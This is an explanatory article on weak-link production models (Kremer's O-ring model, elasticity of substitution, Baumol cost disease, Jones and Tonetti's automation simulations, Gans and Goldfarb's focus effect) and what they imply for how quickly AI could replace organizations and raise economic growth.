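# Weakest-link production and how fast AI can replace whole organizations

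## What does it mean for output to depend on the weakest task?

In weakest-link production, several different tasks must all go well for the output to have its full value. A restaurant needs someone to buy the food, cook it, serve it and keep the books, and even excellent cooking won't keep it open if it never pays its suppliers. This matters for AI because AI systems are good at some of an organization's tasks and bad at others. If the tasks AI does badly limit output, people may remain necessary long after AI does most of the work, and the need for them could then disappear quickly once AI can do the remaining tasks well. How long people remain necessary depends partly on how tasks combine into output, which economists model in two main ways.

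### The O-ring model

The O-ring model is named after a rubber seal. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a joint in the right solid rocket motor, where the seals meant to hold back hot gas failed. It found no sign that any other part of the shuttle had contributed. The seals, called O-rings, were cheap parts among thousands, and cold weather at launch made them malfunction.

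Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a production function on this pattern, that is, a formula for a firm's output given what goes into it. Making the product takes n tasks. Each worker has a quality q, the share of the product's full value that one can expect to survive that worker's handling. A q of 0.95 can mean a 95% chance of perfect work and a 5% chance of ruin, or it can mean work that always takes 5% off the value. Expected output is

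E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

where k is capital such as machines and buildings, α governs how much extra capital adds, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when nobody makes a mistake. What sets the formula apart is the bracket, in which the qualities multiply.

Suppose a product requires ten tasks to go right, and each does 99% of the time. All ten go right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If one task's success rate drops to 50%, the success rate for the whole product falls to about 46%. Making the other nine tasks perfect would raise it only to 50%, while restoring the weak task to 99% would bring it back to about 90%. In Kremer's example, quality halves in two tasks, machine maintenance and accounting, across an entire economy. Output falls by 75%, and so does the gain from being better at any other task, which gives everyone else less reason to acquire skill.

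Small differences in reliability compound across tasks. A team with a 95% chance of succeeding at each of ten tasks completes all ten 60% of the time, while a team with a 99% chance does so 90% of the time. With a hundred tasks, the figures fall to 0.6% and 37%.

Kremer's main result is that competition sorts skilled workers into firms with other skilled workers. The gain from putting a slightly better worker on one task is proportional to the product of the qualities on all the other tasks, so the firm whose staff already make few mistakes will pay the most for another careful worker. If a product needs two tasks and the four available workers have qualities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, pairing like with like yields 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 units, while mixed pairs yield 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. This sorting is one explanation for why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail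 banks.

The same arithmetic applies when a machine takes the careful colleague's place. David Autor argued in 2015 that when automation makes some steps cheaper or more reliable, it raises the value of "the remaining human links in the production chain" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022). Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* extends Kremer's model to AI by letting workers spend the time they save on the tasks they still do.

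Some of the model's assumptions are questionable once AI does part of the work. Kremer assumes that mistakes are independent, but copies of a single AI model working on several tasks may well share flaws. If one common flaw caused every failure, ten tasks that each succeed 99% of the time would all succeed together 99% of the time, not 90%. The number of tasks also depends partly on how the work is described. Kremer's waiter can count as one task with a quality of 0.97, or as three (taking the order, serving the food, collecting the check) with a quality of about 0.99 each, so a list of a firm's tasks isn't enough to tell how fragile the firm is.

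Firms can also protect against a weak link with a backup, such as the second pilot Kremer mentions. If two independent attempts at a task each have a 50% chance of success, at least one will succeed 75% of the time, though this helps only if someone can tell the good result from the bad one. Inspection between stages helps too. One of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of the figure, and Rembrandt would add the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. In this sequential version of the model, the most skilled workers take the last stages because a mistake there destroys the most accumulated value. A person who checks the final result of a series of AI steps is in much the same position.

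### The elasticity of substitution

Models of automation more often use a different formula, in which a single number, the elasticity of substitution (σ), determines how much a weak task reduces output. It measures how far firms shift from one input to another when relative prices change. For example, if one input becomes 10% cheaper relative to another and firms respond by using about 5% more of it relative to the other, σ is about 0.5. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from each end of the range. Self-checkout machines substitute easily for cashiers, while an autopilot complements a pilot, so better autopilots make the pilot more valuable.

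Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, applied the idea to everything a producer needs. A textile maker requires raw materials, knitting machines, trained and healthy workers, electricity, transport, security and a business license, and trouble with any of them can cut output sharply. Jones models output as a kind of average of these inputs, one that leans toward the lowest of them as σ falls. For two equally weighted tasks, done in amounts x₁ and x₂, the formula is

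Y = [½ x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ x₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When both tasks are at 1, Y equals 1. Suppose a machine then raises x₁ without limit while the second task stays at 1. If σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the term for the first task shrinks to zero and Y approaches 2^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.5 this limit is 2, so even infinite productivity in half the tasks only doubles output. The maximum gain shrinks to zero as σ approaches 0 and grows without bound as σ approaches 1.

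| σ | Kind of average | Output with tasks at 1 and 4 | Output with tasks at 1 and infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | minimum | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | harmonic mean | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.8 | between harmonic and geometric | 1.9 | 16 |
| 1 | geometric mean | 2.0 | no limit |
| very large | ordinary mean | 2.5 | no limit |

Knowing only that σ is below one doesn't tell us much, because the ceiling on output is eight times as high at 0.8 as at 0.5. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses this form to forecast growth under AI. It sets σ below one, so output can never exceed the output of the scarcest task. Its simplest example leaves out the weights of one half, which changes the units but not the ratio. With σ at 0.5, output rises from 0.5 to 1, which is again a doubling.

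### Can excellence elsewhere make up for a weak task?

Jones describes Kremer's model as the extreme case in which inputs combine in fixed proportions. That is true of the number of workers, since two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one, but not of their quality. The model multiplies the workers' qualities together, and a product is a geometric mean raised to a power, so quality belongs in the σ = 1 row of the table, where there is no ceiling.

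In the O-ring model, the worst task caps output only if quality, q, cannot exceed one, as when q is a probability of success. Kremer allows values above one in part of the paper, and then higher quality in some tasks can make up for lower quality in another. In the example of ten tasks with one at 50%, raising each of the other nine from 0.99 to about 1.07 would restore the original output. The formula with σ = 0.5 allows much less compensation. If one of its two tasks falls from 1 to 0.5, only an infinite amount of the other would bring output back to 1, and if the first task falls below 0.5, no amount of the other would be enough.

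The choice of formula can determine whether AI appears to outperform people. Suppose an organization of AI systems does nine tasks twice as well as the best people and the tenth only a tenth as well. If the qualities are multiplied, its output is 51 times theirs. The geometric mean, which removes the compounding over ten tasks, still puts it ahead by a factor of about 1.5. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, however, it produces about 30% less than the people do. And if people already do every task perfectly, the AI organization can at best match them on the other nine tasks, so it succeeds a tenth as often.

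None of these cases fits all work. A better drug can make up for clumsy marketing, but a payroll cannot be better than correct. Jones also found that complementarity often has smaller effects than one might expect, because firms keep finding substitutes. Jones noted that rich economies have enough alternatives that a single missing input seldom stops production.

### Tasks, jobs and firms

A task in these models is a piece of work that must happen for the product to exist, whoever or whatever does it. Jones and Tonetti give the example of tilling the soil, which has remained the same task as farmers went from doing it by hand to using an ox and plow, and then a satellite-guided tractor. A job is a bundle of tasks that a firm gives to one person. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats the bundling as the firm's choice. Narrow jobs let people specialize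 but require more coordination. When AI takes over some steps, the best way to divide the remaining ones into jobs can change.

AI can automate or augment a task. Under automation, a machine does the whole task and no person checks it. Under augmentation, a person does the task with AI help or checks what the AI has done. If a lawyer reads every contract that an AI system drafts, the task is augmented, however little the lawyer changes. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task once a dollar spent on machines yields more of it than a dollar spent on wages. The model treats machines and people as perfect substitutes within a task but treats different tasks as complements, so the same AI system can replace a person in one task and make that person's next task more valuable.

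The number of tasks that AI can do is therefore a poor measure of its effect on jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* discusses GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from realistic tasks across many occupations. By February 2026, AI models had matched industry experts on it, but the economic effects of AI were still muted. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* argues that if the tasks in an "80% exposed" job are complements, someone still has to do the other fifth, and the job may even pay better than before. It therefore objects to the common reading that such a job is 80% gone.

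### Three meanings of replacing an organization

The claim that AI will replace whole organizations can mean that AI will be capable of performing every function in them. This is a stricter standard than OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, which Planned Obsolescence (a newsletter on the future of AI edited by Ajeya Cotra) quotes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In weakest-link production, the difference between "most" and "all" can be decisive, because the tasks AI does badly limit total output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people decide which matrix to invert. If an AI system chose matrices badly, inverting them faster would add little to output.

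A different claim is that a new firm run by AI will take customers from existing firms. The new firm can compete on cost and speed as well as quality, and it can choose work that suits it. It can also organize all its work around machines from the start, as the operators of "dark warehouses" have done with buildings that run around the clock and need very little human labor.

The claim can also be that an existing firm will dismiss all its staff and keep operating. This requires AI to be able to do all the necessary work, and it adds the expense of fitting AI into an organization built for people. These events need not happen together. AI could be capable of every function but too expensive to use for some of them, and an old firm could lose its market to an AI-run rival while still employing most of its staff.

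### Why the bar keeps rising

For any of these claims, AI systems have to match the best organization that people can build with the same AI, rather than a firm as it works today, because people can use the AI too. Full replacement is the point at which AI systems alone do as well as that best organization at the same cost.

In the earlier example of a product with ten tasks, people might manage 95% on each task, while an AI system manages 99% on nine of them and 60% on the tenth. A stronger successor might reach 99.9% on the nine and 70% on the tenth.

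| Who does the work | Success with the weaker AI | Success with the stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 60% | 60% |
| AI alone | 55% | 69% |
| AI on nine tasks, a person on the tenth | 87% | 94% |

The stronger AI overtakes the old all-human firm but still clearly loses to the human-plus-AI team, which has also improved. If the AI had improved only at the nine tasks it already did well, AI alone would have reached 59%, and its gap with the team would have grown from 32 points to 35. Progress on tasks that both organizations give to AI cancels out of the comparison. The remaining difference comes from the bottleneck task, where the AI is at 70% and the person is at 95%.

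The newsletter Planned Obsolescence proposes measuring how close a sector is to full replacement by asking how much output it would lose if all the people left. Farming would lose all of its output, though removing the machines would also cut yields by well over 90%. These losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines are complements. A sector reaches what the newsletter calls adequacy when machines alone can first produce anything, parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached supremacy, since a person paired with an engine can draw against another engine only by deferring to their own engine on every move. Full replacement falls between parity and supremacy, where removing the people would no longer reduce output.

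Lower costs can bring that point forward. Say an attempt at the product costs the human-plus-AI team $100, of which $60 pays for the person, and costs the stronger AI alone $45. Each success then costs the team about $106 and the AI alone about $65. The AI organization is already the better choice at its 69% success rate if a failure only means throwing away a bad unit and trying again, but it is still far from competitive if a failure destroys a shuttle.

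The human-plus-AI benchmark also assumes that someone has built the best such organization. Existing firms may take years to rearrange their work around AI. In the meantime, a new firm run by AI could beat every competitor in its market, even if people with the same AI could have done better.

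## How much do a few unautomated tasks hold back output, and for how long?

In the earlier example with two equally weighted tasks and σ at 0.5, unlimited productivity in one task only doubled output. A real economy has thousands of tasks, and some cost far more than others. Jones and Tonetti extend the calculation to this case. They use each group of tasks' share of total cost, which they can estimate from national accounts, instead of the tasks' weights, which nobody can observe.

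### The gain from automating some tasks perfectly

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at one group of tasks and nothing else changes. Let X be the output of that group, R the output of all the other tasks, and a and b the two weights:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a × X^((σ−1)/σ) + b × R^((σ−1)/σ)

In a competitive economy, a group's share of total cost equals its term on the right divided by the left-hand side. If s is the first group's cost share before the change, the other tasks have the share

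1 − s = b × (R/Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

As X grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero, as in the two-task example. The new level of output, Y*, then satisfies

(Y*)^((σ−1)/σ) = b × R^((σ−1)/σ)

Dividing both sides by the old Y^((σ−1)/σ) makes the right-hand side equal to 1 − s, and solving for the ratio gives

Y*/Y = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The weights have dropped out, so the gain depends only on σ and on what the automated tasks used to cost.

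| Cost share of the automated tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If everything software now does became free and unlimited, GDP would rise by 0.9% at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use. Just doubling productivity in those tasks would deliver about four-fifths of that gain.

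Their next case is cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. Labor receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. Automating all of it perfectly multiplies output by 1.5^0.43, or about 1.19, which they give as an 18% gain. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a similar figure from the published version of Jones's essay on AI and the economy. There Jones assumes that cognitive labor makes up half of all inputs and finds that replacing it raises GDP by 19%, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.2.

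In all these figures, the remaining tasks are unchanged and the displaced workers do nothing. In the case of cognitive work, those workers earn half of all pay. If they moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labor in those tasks would double, and output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. A displaced accountant won't immediately be a good electrician, so the gain would at first be between the two. Investment in new machines and buildings could then raise it further.

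For small improvements, σ hardly matters. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, uses the standard result that a modest cost saving raises productivity by about the size of the saving times the share of costs it applies to. In one of its scenarios for 2030, labor accounts for 60% of costs, AI affects 30% of labor's tasks, firms use it for 40% of the work on those tasks, and each use cuts costs by 36% (0.45 in logarithms). Productivity then rises by about 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45, or 3.2%.

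Disputes about the coming decade often concern inputs of this kind. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year. Weak links become important later, once AI has made some tasks so cheap that further savings on them are worth little.

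### How strongly do tasks complement each other?

Since the table's figures vary so much with σ, the case for slow growth depends on σ being well below one. Nobody observes substitution between thousands of tasks, so Jones and Tonetti infer σ from the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. If machines always did the same set of tasks, the two elasticities would be equal. But firms also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labor look more substitutable than the tasks are. The elasticity between capital and labor is therefore an upper bound on σ.

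Most estimates of that elasticity are below one. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues that puts the average at 0.3, a 2021 study by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval that finds 0.5 to 0.7, and 2025 work by Alwyn Young that finds 0.4 to 0.5.

They also look at spending on computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have devoted a growing share of their spending to it as it became cheaper. The share of US business income paid to computers rose in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%, but has since fallen to 3.0%. The model can account for the earlier rise if firms were then finding new tasks for computers to do.

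This evidence supports a σ below one more firmly than it supports any particular value. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, following earlier work that relied on an estimate across three broad groups of occupations, and they note that some estimates exceed one. Charles Jones, who co-wrote both papers, has used 0.3 and 0.5 within a single year. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the gain from automating a third of the economy from 19% to 50%.

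None of these estimates measures σ inside a single firm. Economy-wide figures partly reflect customers' choices. If haircuts become expensive, people get fewer of them and buy more of other things. This appears as substitution in national statistics, even though each haircut takes as much work as before. The tasks behind a single product may well be harder to substitute for one another than these figures suggest. A firm can sometimes get around this by redesigning the product or buying the missing piece from a supplier.

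A firm can also hire more people, whereas the economy as a whole cannot add to its supply of them. A firm whose tasks combine in fixed proportions (σ close to zero) might automate, at negligible expense, tasks that made up 90% of its costs. With the same people on the remaining tasks, it would produce no more than before, as the formula predicts. But each unit would cost a tenth as much, so the firm could spend its old budget on more people for those tasks and produce ten times as much, provided wages hold steady and customers want the output.

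The economy can therefore grow slowly even during rapid upheaval among firms. AI could take over the whole software industry yet add only 1% or 2% to GDP. A firm that has automated nine-tenths of its work can quickly overtake its rivals while people still do the last tenth.

### The Baumol effect

As some tasks become cheap, an economy ends up spending most of its money on the others. William Baumol described this in the 1960s, and economists call it the Baumol effect or cost disease. A string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes to perform as it did two centuries ago. Factory workers have become far more productive and better paid, so musicians' pay has had to rise too, to keep them from taking other work. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

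Suppose two tasks each account for half of all costs, and σ is 0.5. If the first becomes ten times cheaper, the second's share of costs rises to 76%. If the first becomes a hundred times cheaper, the second's share reaches 91%. Overall productivity growth is an average of growth in the two tasks, weighted by their cost shares, so as the fast-improving task's share shrinks, overall growth eventually falls to the rate of the slow one.

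Automation works against this by moving more tasks from people to machines. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that the two forces can balance, because better machines reduce the share of income that goes to capital while automating more tasks increases it. An economy can then grow at a steady rate for a long time while it automates more and more of its work.

Such a balance might help explain why average income in the US has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones points out that electricity, engines, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that period without changing the long-run rate. Perhaps keeping growth at 2% requires a new technology of that importance every few decades, and AI is the latest. Jones considers this possible but also thinks AI could speed growth up, since it might eventually do every task people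 do.

Jones also argues that weak links could bring AI's harms sooner than its benefits. Large gains require progress on almost every link in the chain, but someone using AI to attack the financial system needs to break only one.

### Where past productivity growth came from

Jones and Tonetti measure how much past growth depended on moving tasks from people to machines. They study growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more workers and capital do not explain. It averaged 1.2% a year in US private business between 1950 and 2023.

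In one sense, automation contributed nothing to this. A firm switches a task to machines when they become as cheap as people, so at the moment of switching it saves no money. The benefit comes afterwards, because the task now improves at the pace of machines. Jones and Tonetti therefore split productivity growth into two parts:

productivity growth = baseline + (capital's share of income × machines' lead)

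The baseline combines people's improvement at their tasks with all other sources of productivity. The lead is how much faster machines improve than people do, in percentage points a year.

The baseline estimate starts from labor productivity, which grew by 2.3% a year after adjusting for labor's share of income. People contributed to this growth by concentrating on fewer tasks as machines took over the others. In the model, this effect is about 2.4% a year, which is the fraction of human tasks that machines take over each year (1.7%) divided by 1 − σ. Subtracting it leaves a baseline of about −0.1%, so nearly all productivity growth must have come from machines. With capital receiving 35% of income, the machines' lead over the baseline is about 3.6 percentage points a year.

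This calculation assumes that firms first automate the tasks that use more labor than average. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, and that the reverse is true of walking and seeing.

They then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. By 2023 capital's share of income would have been almost nothing, instead of the actual 42%, because machines would have become ever cheaper at work that no longer limited output. The economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. If automation had stopped in 1987 instead, carmaking would have lost at least 57% of its later productivity growth, retail and software 50%, and computer manufacturing 20%.

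The 1.7% is the least certain input. To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks in each sector that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. The tool then estimated how far firms had automated each task by different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called this use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results.

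If the true automation rate was half ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' lead in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The choice of σ matters less. At σ = 0.1, freezing automation in 1950 would have reduced productivity growth by at least 57%. At σ = 0.5, the reduction is 134%, and the baseline falls to −0.9% a year, which would mean that people got steadily worse at their tasks or that the economy used its resources less and less efficiently. Neither seems likely over seventy years, so if σ is 0.5, automation was probably slower than ChatGPT estimated.

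### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A richer economy pays for more research, which improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks and make the economy richer still. Both of their simulations start in 2020, with σ at 0.3 and people improving at their tasks by 0.5% a year. In one, machines improve as fast as they did in US private business as a whole. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry.

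| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth later on | 2.5% in 2075 | almost 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

Infinite income is a mathematical limit that no actual economy could reach. It means that growth keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it. The year 2060 is not a forecast either, because the simulated economy starts out growing at 4.2% a year, about twice the long-run US rate. Jones and Tonetti treat the two simulations as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture.

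The exact numbers have changed across revisions of the model. In the slower simulation, income in 2060 was 19% above trend in the January 2026 version, 13% in the March version, and 15% in slides Jones presented in May, which used a later run. The faster simulation reaches 13% growth in those slides, compared with almost 10% in the March version. In all three versions, growth based on past patterns stays close to 2% for decades.

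Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly the loop feeds back on itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number, Φ, which is approximately

Φ ≈ (people's yearly improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / output growth

When Φ is above one, each round of research and automation sets off a larger round. The private business figures give Φ = (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7)/3%, or roughly one. The computer industry's automation rate of about 4% gives roughly two. The economy's long-run path therefore depends on whether the automation rate is above or below 1.75% a year, and ChatGPT's estimates are too rough to settle that. The next few decades look much the same either way, because the economy approaches its long-run path slowly.

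In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that little in this model is specific to AI. Responding to the January version, Coey objects that it assumes new ideas improve machines at every task in a fixed pattern, whereas companies have strong reasons to aim research at whatever is holding them back. One reply is that companies had the same reasons in the past, so the historical automation rate already reflects those efforts. The objection changes the forecast only if AI makes research on bottleneck tasks more effective than it used to be. Coey thinks this is plausible because AI could help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments.

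Coey also suggests adding "digital labor" to the model, a stock of AI workers that grows with investment, so that slow growth in human labor no longer limits output. The existing model partly allows for this already, because it treats any machine that does a task without human help as capital, and firms can always buy more capital. Relabeling AI as labor makes a difference only if AI workers can do the tasks that earlier machines did badly. The model also lacks a loop in which AI research improves AI itself, and that loop may have its own bottlenecks.

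Coey also objects that the model leaves out tasks that people and machines do together. In the model, either a machine or a person does each task, so better machines never help a person do it faster. If AI can make nurses or electricians more productive at the tasks that limit output, growth could speed up before machines can do those tasks alone. The assumed rate at which people improve, 0.5% a year, would then be too low.

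### Does the past cover general-purpose AI?

Most earlier machines did only a few kinds of task, and engineers had to design a new machine for each new use. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, argues that this changed about a decade ago, when AI systems began to apply what they had learned in one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect of this change. McCluskey expects robots to match a typical person at general labor by about 2030 and the economy to grow by at least 30% a year by 2040.

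This view requires automation to move much faster than it has in the past. People still did 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines kept taking over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, the past rate, they would need more than a century to bring that share down to 3%. Reaching 3% by 2030 would require a rate of about 23% a year.

McCluskey's main evidence is the rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which the research organization METR measures, along with similar progress on other tests of cognitive work. Extending that trend to physical work is a further inference, which McCluskey supports with recent research on robot dexterity. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to keep doing for decades, such as comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. McCluskey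 expects that by about 2030 machines will be more productive than people at any of these tasks that growth requires.

McCluskey also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor, which is only partly right. If energy or land became the scarcest input, σ would still determine how much that shortage reduced output. But the economy could relieve it more quickly than a labor shortage, since robots can build power plants much faster than a society can raise and train more workers.

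Korinek and colleagues show that output depends heavily on the speed of automation, even in a model with weak links. They assume three paths for that speed rather than estimating it from past data. In the most modest path, AI makes GDP 1.6% higher in 2030 than it would otherwise have been. In the middle path, the gain is 8.3%. In the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32% higher, and the economy is growing by 15% a year.

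Output grows rapidly on the extreme path even with σ at 0.5, no advances in robots and very little help from faster research. In this model, displaced office workers can move to other occupations and the stock of capital can grow, so output rises by more than it would if the other tasks stayed as they were. The three paths have no probabilities attached, but the extreme one shows that weak links alone don't guarantee decades of slow growth. The forecast of 13% above trend in 2060 also requires machines to keep taking over tasks at roughly their historical pace.

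### If a few tasks always need people

Jones and Tonetti run each simulation under three assumptions about the last tasks: machines eventually take over every task, they never take over the last 3%, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. In a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, explosive growth was likewise possible if AI fully automated both production and research, but bottlenecks could prevent it.

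If machines take over every task, capital's share of income rises to 100% and growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, the Baumol effect eventually dominates. Machines become so cheap that almost all income goes to the people doing those tasks, and growth slows to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they improve. In the simulation based on the computer industry, the explosion around 2060 then no longer happens. In the one based on private business, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years because the economy is still far from running out of tasks to automate.

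Output can still grow enormously with a permanent bottleneck of this kind. By the model's formulas, automating 97% of tasks instead of 81%, with unlimited machine productivity in all of them, would raise output per person to about 18 times its 2023 level, even if people never became more productive at the rest. Most of that increase comes from everyone moving into the few remaining tasks, so it depends on displaced workers being able to do those tasks well.

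In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) suggest that the last tasks will eventually be automated, but slowly. Their model assumes that machines learn a task from data, and that doing the task produces more data. When tasks are complements, an economy cannot keep expanding the easy tasks while neglecting the hard ones, so it has to keep doing the tasks for which data are scarce. This generates the data that machines need to automate them. Complementarity, which slows growth in Jones and Tonetti's model, here helps bring about full automation in the long run.

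The final stretch takes a long time because the share of tasks that people do declines as a power law. If that share were proportional to one divided by elapsed time, going from 10% to 5% would take as long as the whole period before it, and going from 5% to 2.5% would take twice as long as that. At the constant rate that Jones and Tonetti estimate, by contrast, each halving takes about 41 years. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, people keep the last tasks because they do them more cheaply than machines, even where machines could do the work.

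Data from one task can also help machines learn another, so automation can spread from task to task. If such links connect all tasks, full automation follows in the long run whatever the value of σ, but weak links between a data-rich core of industries and the rest of the economy can delay it considerably. The paper also finds that companies don't consider how their production adds to everyone's data. When tasks are strong complements, society would gain from putting more machines to work early on tasks with little data, even if this lowered current output somewhat.

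The model gives no dates. The slow decline comes from a version with a fixed capital stock. Once the economy can invest in more machines, growth explodes in finite time, even with strongly complementary tasks and steeply diminishing returns to data. Wages still stagnate in the long run, because the shrinking range of tasks people are paid to do offsets the gains from better machines.

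## Why can automating part of a job make the remaining worker more valuable?

In Gans and Goldfarb's version of the O-ring model, unlike in Jones and Tonetti's model, automating one task can improve how well people do the others, because they can spend the saved time on them. A manager who no longer has to schedule meetings, for example, can spend longer preparing for a difficult negotiation. This improvement, known as the focus effect, makes a human-plus-AI team harder for AI alone to outperform. In the earlier example with ten tasks, the team succeeded 94% of the time and the stronger AI alone 69%. If the person used the freed hours to raise their success rate on the tenth task from 95% to 99%, the team would succeed 98% of the time.

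### How the worker's time is divided

A job in the model has n tasks, and output is the product of their qualities. The worker has h hours to divide among them. Spending h_s hours on task s gives it a quality of a × h_s, where a is the quality that one hour produces. Output is highest when the worker spends the same time on every task, so each gets h/n hours and output is

Y = (ah/n)^n

The firm can also rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality, θ, and takes none of the worker's time. Once machines do k tasks, the worker has h/(n−k) hours for each of the others, and output becomes

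Y = θ^k × (ah/(n−k))^(n−k)

This is higher than before if

θ > (ah/n) × ((n−k)/n)^((n−k)/k)

The first factor on the right, ah/n, is the quality the worker used to achieve on each task. The second factor is below one as long as the worker has at least one task left. A machine can therefore raise output by taking over a task even if it does that task worse than the worker did.

Suppose a job has four tasks, the worker has four hours, a is 1 and θ is 0.8. At first the worker spends an hour on each task and does each at a quality of 1.

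| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output | Machine quality needed for this step to raise output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.90 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.56 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.05 | 1 |
| 4 | none | 0.41 | 4 |

Automating the first task lowers its quality by a fifth but raises the quality of each of the other three by a third, so output nearly doubles. Once two tasks are automated, the worker achieves a quality of 2 on each of the remaining two. Automating a third task would lower its quality from 2 to 0.8 and raise the last task's quality from 2 to 4, which would reduce output because the product of the two qualities would fall from 4 to 3.2.

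Automating the last task is the hardest step to justify because the worker has no other task to spend the freed time on. Before costs, it is worthwhile only if the machine at least matches the quality a person reaches by spending all their time on the task, which is 4 in this example. Gans and Goldfarb describe this as a rising "barrier" to automating the last tasks (quoted in Clark (2026), *Import AI 440*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research). The barrier is higher in jobs with more tasks. In a job with 20 tasks, a machine 38% as good as the worker can take over the first task, but to take over the last it must be 20 times as good as the worker originally was.

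### Wages and machine costs lower the bar

A firm cares about profit, and a worker usually costs more than a machine. Let w be the worker's wage, r the rent for a machine that does one task, and R the firm's revenue when the worker does only the last task. Automating that task loses a fraction 1 − θ/(ah) of revenue and saves w − r. The firm gains if

θ > ah × (1 − (w − r)/R)

In the example, a saving worth 10% of revenue lowers the bar from 4 to 3.6, and a saving worth half of revenue lowers it to 2. If the job's output is worth far more than the wage, the saving hardly lowers the bar.

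It can fall much further when quantity makes up for quality, because the firm can rent extra machines to replace the lost output. Suppose the worker costs $100 for the four hours and each machine costs $5 per task.

| Tasks automated | Total cost | Cost per unit of output at θ = 0.8 | Cost per unit of output at θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | $105 | $55 | $49 |
| 2 | $110 | $43 | $34 |
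| 3 | $115 | $56 | $39 |
| 4 | $20 | $49 | $30 |

The cheapest arrangement keeps the person on two tasks when machine quality is 0.8 but uses only machines when it is 0.9, with the switch at about 0.85. Even at 0.9, the machine is worse at every task than the person was at the start. It then takes several full sets of machines to match the output of one worker plus two machines, but each set costs only $20.

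This works for products that add up, such as routine translations that customers buy by the page. But a defendant can't replace a good lawyer with five poor ones, so the bar for such work stays closer to 4.

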